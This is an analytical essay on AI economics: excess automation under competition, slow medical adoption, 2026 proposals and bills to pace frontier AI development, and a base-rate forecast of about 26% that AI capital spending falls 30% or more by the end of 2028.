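Suppose a worker costs $100, AI can do the same job for $30, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and they spend half of their income on the industry's products. Replacing a worker then saves a company $70 (s) and reduces the industry's sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35 (ℓ). If k is $100 and there are five companies, they automate 63% of tasks, although 35% would maximize their combined profits. They gain $2.20 per job from automation instead of $6.10, and more workers lose their jobs. A tax of $28 on each automated task would bring automation back to 35%. A universal basic income would help the workers but would not change how much the companies automate.

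In this model, companies automate too much if several of them compete, automation is profitable for each, and displaced workers don't recover all of their income. If workers soon found equally good jobs, ℓ would be close to zero and the excess would disappear. The example also assumes that workers spend a lot on their own industry's products. A bank clerk doesn't spend half of her pay on banking, so the figure makes more sense for the economy as a whole. Company owners would then also spend some of the savings from automation, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that this doesn't eliminate the excess.

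### Where people may use AI too little

In late 2025, fewer than one in five American companies told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Many may have had good reasons to wait, as factory owners did with electric motors, so slow adoption doesn't prove that people use AI too little.

The evidence from medicine is more convincing. Kristina Lång and colleagues tested AI in breast-cancer screening in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every scan, but for half the women, AI picked out the scans that needed a second reader. Doctors using AI found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading. The first results came out in 2023, and two years later most European screening programmes still had two people read every scan.

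People can also die because of delays in science. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. In a second model, Jones finds that if AI halved death rates, society should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 29%, compared with about 5% if it only made people richer. These limits apply to a choice between using AI now and never using it. A short delay would do much less harm than never using it. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 6 million more deaths, equal to 0.07% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points.

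Delaying a program that reads breast scans makes little sense, because the program poses no such risk. Society could therefore be using AI too little in medicine while companies develop the most powerful models too fast.

### Steps toward restraint in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so people inside the industry evidently recognize the kind of race that Armstrong and colleagues described.

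Amodei called for a slowdown in September and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. For example, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. He still opposes a complete pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead.

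Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones.

These delays would probably buy little time. Lifland and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also estimated the effects of waiting periods, shown here with the figures already given for the six-week delay and for Larsen and Dean's limit on computing:

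| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one training run by six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research |
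| Limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing | About a year for an intelligence explosion |

The effects are small because researchers can keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly weaker. All the estimates except perhaps the last come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they could share the same errors. Lifland thinks the estimate for the six-week delay is slightly too low.

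Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could well hurt Anthropic while giving society only a few extra days. This is a good reason to doubt that companies acting alone will slow down much. Similarly, the American ban on CFCs in spray cans did not bring world CFC production down for long. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race by trying to stay in front.

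Companies could agree on shared limits instead. Pachocki has proposed one based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to train models past a set point until the companies were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think this would help, but less than other limits would, partly because companies could game the measure (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

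Laws could bind every American company, but Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious than Amodei's essays. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reported in October that a draft bill Anthropic had shown to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is the only one that would let regulators limit how fast AI capabilities grow, and the only one with a Republican backer.

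None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in that period, from 27 hours of skilled human work to about five months.

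## How to turn the historical record into a forecast for AI

Most of the large construction booms in technology have ended in busts. A forecast for AI must also give a probability and specify what will fall, by how much and by what date, so that someone can check it later. Estimating that probability from the record takes some data and a lot of judgement.

### Writing the question

A badly worded forecasting question can miss the event it is about. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus agreed that a crash by the end of 2026 would mean at least two of three things: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $51 billion in the quarter to October 2025, so it could have fallen by 80%, which almost anyone would call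 a crash, without meeting that condition.

For capital expenditure, the question could be: "Will the combined spending reported by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle for any two consecutive quarters ending by December 31, 2028 be at least 30% below their highest earlier two-quarter total?" One quarter would be too short, because a late delivery of chips can move billions of dollars from one quarter to the next. A full year could hide a sharp fall that began midway through. If quarterly spending held steady until mid-2028 and then halved, the second-half total would be down 50%, but the full-year total would be down only 25%, which is short of the threshold. The count should also include leases that begin in each quarter, so that a switch from buying data centres to leasing them doesn't look like a bust.

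A question about share prices could be "Will the PHLX index of chip companies close at least 40% below its highest earlier close on any day up to December 31, 2028?" The question specifies the starting point because two people who forecast "a 40% fall" could otherwise mean very different things. The index lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026. If it began October near its peak, another fall of 20% would put it 40% below that peak, while a 40% fall from the price at the end of November would put it 55% below.

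To track AI use, forecasters could ask, "Will the share of American companies that tell the Census Bureau they use AI fall at least a quarter below its earlier peak, for three surveys in a row, by December 31, 2028?" The answer would show whether companies had backed away from AI, but not whether they had used too much of it. To settle that, forecasters would also need an agreed estimate of the harm to other people.

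### From three in four to even odds

The rest of this forecast is about capital expenditure. It starts from the finding that three in four build-out booms ended in a bust, which is a probability of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1 in favor of a bust. Odds are easier to work with here because we can update them by multiplying by one factor for each new piece of evidence.

The 75% is less certain than it looks, because booms come in clusters. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites 37 busts among 51 innovations. If the innovations came in groups of ten, and outcomes within each group were moderately alike (r = 0.46 in the formula given earlier), the 51 would provide only about as much information as ten independent cases. The margin of error around 73% would widen from 61–85% to about 42–91%, calculated with a method suited to small samples.

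The 21 industry crashes that Greenwood and colleagues studied are just as clustered, falling into about eight groups by date. Four of the industries had their run-ups in 1928–29, and five in 1999–2000.

Clustering makes the base rate less certain without making busts much less likely, so the best estimate stays at 3 to 1. What might lower it is a feature that AI has and past busts lacked. Warren and Gildea think there is one, because AI revenue so far covers the yearly cost of the data centres in service. The rule for using such evidence is

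new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if a bust is coming) / (chance of the evidence if not).

Suppose that 20% of the booms that ended in busts had enough revenue to cover their costs at this stage, compared with 60% of the booms that did not end in busts. If AI also has enough revenue to cover its costs, the odds of a bust fall from 3 to 1 to even (3 × 0.2/0.6 = 1), which is a 50% chance.

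Those two percentages are guesses, since nobody has published a count. A factor much larger than three would be hard to defend, because the British railway and American power-station booms both began with many paying customers and still ended badly. The factor should be smaller if AI chips wear out or become obsolete sooner than their owners assume, because revenue might then barely cover costs.

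Past busts also had the specialised shares and outside money seen in AI, so these features could raise the odds again. If they were twice as common in booms that ended in busts as in successful ones, the odds would go back up to 2 to 1. But Warren and Gildea do not give figures for how many successful booms had them. If most did, they are no reason to raise the estimate. This forecast leaves them out, which is another judgement.

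### From "ever" to "by the end of 2028"

Even odds of a bust at some point are not even odds of one in the next two years. To add a date, we need a hazard rate, which here is the chance that the bust comes in a given year if it is going to come and has not come yet. If the hazard rate is h, then

chance of a bust by the end of 2028 = chance of a bust ever × [1 − (1 − h)²].

Share prices give a rough estimate of h, the hazard rate. Of the industries that had beaten the market by 100% over two years, 53% crashed within the next two years. If 75% of such industries would eventually crash, then about 70% of the crashes happened within those two years, which implies a hazard rate of about 46% a year. The 53% and 75% figures come from different sets of cases, which may not be comparable.

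Construction reacts more slowly than share prices. British railway shares peaked in 1845, but spending on the lines did not peak until 1847. AI companies have also already signed contracts for much of what they will build in 2027. A hazard rate of 30% therefore seems more reasonable for capital expenditure, and it gives

0.5 × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.5 × 0.51 ≈ 26%.

So the forecast is about one chance in four that spending falls by 30% or more by the end of 2028. The table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay the same:

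| Input | Data or judgement | Value used | Lower forecast | Higher forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of booms that bust | Data, though the thresholds are unpublished | 75% | 10%, if the share is 42% | 39%, if the share is 91% |
| How much likelier the revenue evidence is without a bust | Judgement | 3 times | 12%, if 10 times | 38%, if equally likely |
| Yearly hazard rate | Judgement, with help from share prices | 30% | 14%, if 15% | 38%, if 50% |

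The forecast would be 2% if all three inputs took their lower values and 68% if all three took their higher values. Those extremes are unlikely, but a forecast of 15% or 35% would not be an obvious mistake. The choice of date matters about as much as any of the inputs. With two more years, to the end of 2030, the same method gives 38%.

The base rate also doesn't exactly match the question. Some of the busts in the historical count may have hurt shareholders without cutting construction by 30%. Spending on AI could also fall that far without a loss of confidence, for example if more states banned new data centres. The first problem makes the estimate too high and the second makes it too low, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

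The same method can be used to update the forecast. If 2027 passes without a bust, the chance that one will ever come should drop from 50% to 41%, because a boom that will never bust is more likely to get through the year than one that will. The chance of a bust in 2028 would then be about 12%.

### Why crashes are easier to predict than returns

Greenwood, Shleifer and You wrote *Bubbles for Fama* in response to Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble in advance. Fama argues that if steep price rises were irrational, people who bought after them would on average earn unusually low returns.

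Greenwood and colleagues searched the records of 48 American industries from 1926 to 2014 and found 40 run-ups that met their 100% threshold. In 21 of the 40, prices crashed within two years. For an industry picked at random, the chance of a crash was 14%. In other countries, 53 of 107 run-ups ended in a crash.

Yet Fama was right about the average return. Two years after the run-up, the 21 industries that crashed had lost 42% and the other 19 had gained 46%, so the average return was almost exactly zero. The whole market also returned about zero over the same periods, so buyers did no worse than other investors in shares, although Treasury bills would have returned more.

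Early buyers also lost less in crashes than the size of the falls suggests, because prices usually kept rising first. In the industries that crashed, prices peaked six months after the run-up on average, at a level 30% higher. Computer hardware qualified as a run-up in March 1999. Its shares rose another 113% over 17 months and then fell by 68%, so someone who bought in March 1999 lost 32%. Precious-metal shares crashed by 48% after their run-up in 1979, but an investor who held for the full two years still gained 9%.

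Even a famous crash can matter little over longer periods. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn't equate with bubbles* describes research in which American technology shares returned 14.1% a year over 29 years, compared with 10.0% for the whole market. Even investors who bought technology shares in March 2000, when the dot-com crash began, were still ahead of the market.

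The largest run-ups fit Fama's view less well. In the 15 cases where an industry had beaten the market by 150%, its return over the next two years averaged 28 percentage points below that of Treasury bills. Buying in such booms was probably not a reasonable gamble, since the winners gained far too little to make up for the losers, but 15 cases are too few to rule out bad luck.

Greenwood and colleagues also looked for features that distinguished the run-ups that crashed from those that did not. Run-ups were more likely to crash when prices had become more volatile, when the rise had sped up, when many companies had issued new shares, when the newest companies had risen most, and when the whole market had become expensive relative to earnings. Heavy trading and sales growth did not help to distinguish the two groups. With so many features and only 40 cases, some would look useful by chance.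 The results held up fairly well when the researchers corrected for this, and volatility and share issues also helped to predict crashes abroad.

Greenwood applied these clues to AI in an interview with Guo (2026), *Are we in an AI bubble?*. In January 2026 he thought AI shares were expensive, but less so than shares at the peak of past bubbles. Some had become more volatile, but prices were not accelerating much. He called this an "early bubble". Since then, AI companies have begun to issue more shares, though not always enough to meet the study's threshold of a 5% increase in a company's share count within a year. Alphabet's sale of $12.4 billion, for example, was well under 1% of its value.

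The 53% crash rate is a poor fit for AI shares because AI companies make up so much of the market. Suppose an industry starts at 40% of the market and doubles while all other shares stay flat. The market rises by 40%, so the industry beats it by 60 percentage points, whereas a small industry with the same gain would beat it by nearly 100. Among industries that had beaten the market by 50 points, the crash rate was 20%. The rate for AI is probably between 20% and 53%, but no past industry was large enough to show where.

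*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) repeated the study with data up to 2024 and with a separate set of industries from 1871 to 1938. In both, prices were flat on average after a boom. The paper also concluded that after an industry's stock prices double within a single year, large gains and large losses both become more likely. Greenwood and his co-authors, who measured booms over two years, found that only crashes became more likely. If Goetzmann and colleagues are right, a boom in AI stocks is a reason to raise the estimated probability of both a crash and another surge.

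Goetzmann and colleagues warn against precise odds for rare events. In 65 of the months they examined, the American market as a whole had doubled over the previous three years. In ten of those cases, it lost the whole gain within the next five years. But many of those months can come from the same historical episode, so the ten reversals may represent only one or two events. They write that odds from so few cases "should be treated as anecdote, not evidence".

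Goetzmann had earlier found a much lower hazard rate for national stock markets. Those that doubled in a year had a 6.9% chance of halving in the next year and a 17.2% chance of halving within five, which implies a risk of about 3% a year after the first year. These rates are too low for a single industry such as AI, but they suggest that the risk falls once a boom has lasted a year or two.

### How earlier predictions of an AI bust turned out

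Few of the people who warned between 2023 and 2025 of an AI bust gave both a date and a way to measure it, so few of their forecasts can be scored. The bet between Remmelt and Marcus is an exception. Remmelt would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026, and Marcus would pay $25,000 if there was one. Those terms break even if the chance of a crash is one in six, so Remmelt presumably thought it was higher.

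The bet has a few weeks left, but Remmelt has almost certainly lost. Anthropic earned more than $400 million in the first half of 2025 alone, and far more in 2026. A crash would therefore require both of the other conditions to be met, but OpenAI and Nvidia were each earning several times the amounts in the bet.

The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If there is no crash, a forecast of one in six scores 0.03, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and a forecast of 90% scores 0.81. The 26% forecast above will score 0.07 if spending holds up and 0.55 if it doesn't.

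Prediction markets have also offered contracts on an AI industry downturn. The contract for a downturn by the end of 2025 stood at 0% after it expired, according to Accrue's *AI Industry Downturn by December 31 2025*, a page from a site that collects market prices. A contract for a downturn by the end of March 2026 also ended at 0%. These contracts and the bet covered much of the same period, so together they count as little more than one failed prediction.

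The absence of an AI bust from 2023 to 2025 is still mild evidence against the most pessimistic views. If the chance of a bust had been 40% a year, the chance of avoiding one for all three years would have been 22%. At 15% a year, it would have been 61%, so the evidence favours the lower figure by a factor of nearly three.

They are much weaker evidence that no bust is coming. *What Is a Market Bubble?* (Hoenig, 2026) recounts that in December 1996 the economist Robert Shiller told the chair of the Federal Reserve that share prices were irrationally high. The S&P 500 index then roughly doubled in a little over three years before losing almost half its value, but even at its lowest point it was above its level on the day of the warning. Shiller is now famous for spotting the bubble, but if he had predicted a crash by the end of 1998, he would have been wrong.

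Many current warnings may be right but can't be scored as forecasts because they have no date. In *Valuing AI* (2026), the investor Jeremy Grantham says the bubble in American shares will burst "sooner or later". The economist Servaas Storm argues that the boom in AI data centres "will pop" because revenue will not grow enough to pay for them.

### What other forecasters expect

Wilkins (2026) reports in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* that researchers at the University of Cambridge and London Business School used language models to score 170 years of articles in *The Economist* for signs of speculation. They put the chance that AI was in a bubble in September 2026 at 97%, compared with 94% for the period before the dot-com crash. They also found that the press often raises false alarms, and that warnings are more informative when they are unusually intense.

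However, *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) notes that two other statistical methods gave only about 40%, and that none of these figures is the chance of an imminent crash. We would again need a hazard rate to turn them into a dated forecast. If every bubble eventually bursts, and the 46% rate for share prices is right, the 40–97% range implies a 28–69% chance that an AI bubble bursts by the end of 2028.

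*Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger* (Powell, 2026) describes work by Greenwood and Christian Stolborg on 5,306 cases in which a company's shares at least doubled in a year and later lost half their value. Fewer than 10% of press articles about these companies used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued", even near the peak. Powell concludes that widespread warnings are reassuring, but because all of these shares crashed, the finding can't show whether warnings are more common in booms that end well. A stronger result is that crashes were more likely when analysts were more optimistic. When their forecasts of long-term growth were one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher, the chance of a crash rose from 67% to 75%.

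Internet searches are not a reliable signal either. The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* gives several examples of investments that fell sharply in the year after searches for them peaked, but it acknowledges that many other surges in searches were not followed by such a fall. Prices kept rising for weeks after searches for "AI stocks" peaked.

On October 10, 2026, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of the year at 6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). If the risk stayed the same, 6% over those 82 days would be about 24% over a year. The 26% forecast for capital expenditure implies a lower chance in its first year, 15%.

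Some of the difference makes sense, because "the AI bubble bursts" suggests a fall in share prices, which can drop faster than construction. Traders may also overpay for unlikely outcomes, since a contract that costs six cents can pay a dollar. The price also predates the heavy selling of November, which would give traders a reason to raise their estimate. That selling is a weaker reason to raise the forecast for capital expenditure, because most of the companies in that question can still pay for much of their construction with profits from other businesses.
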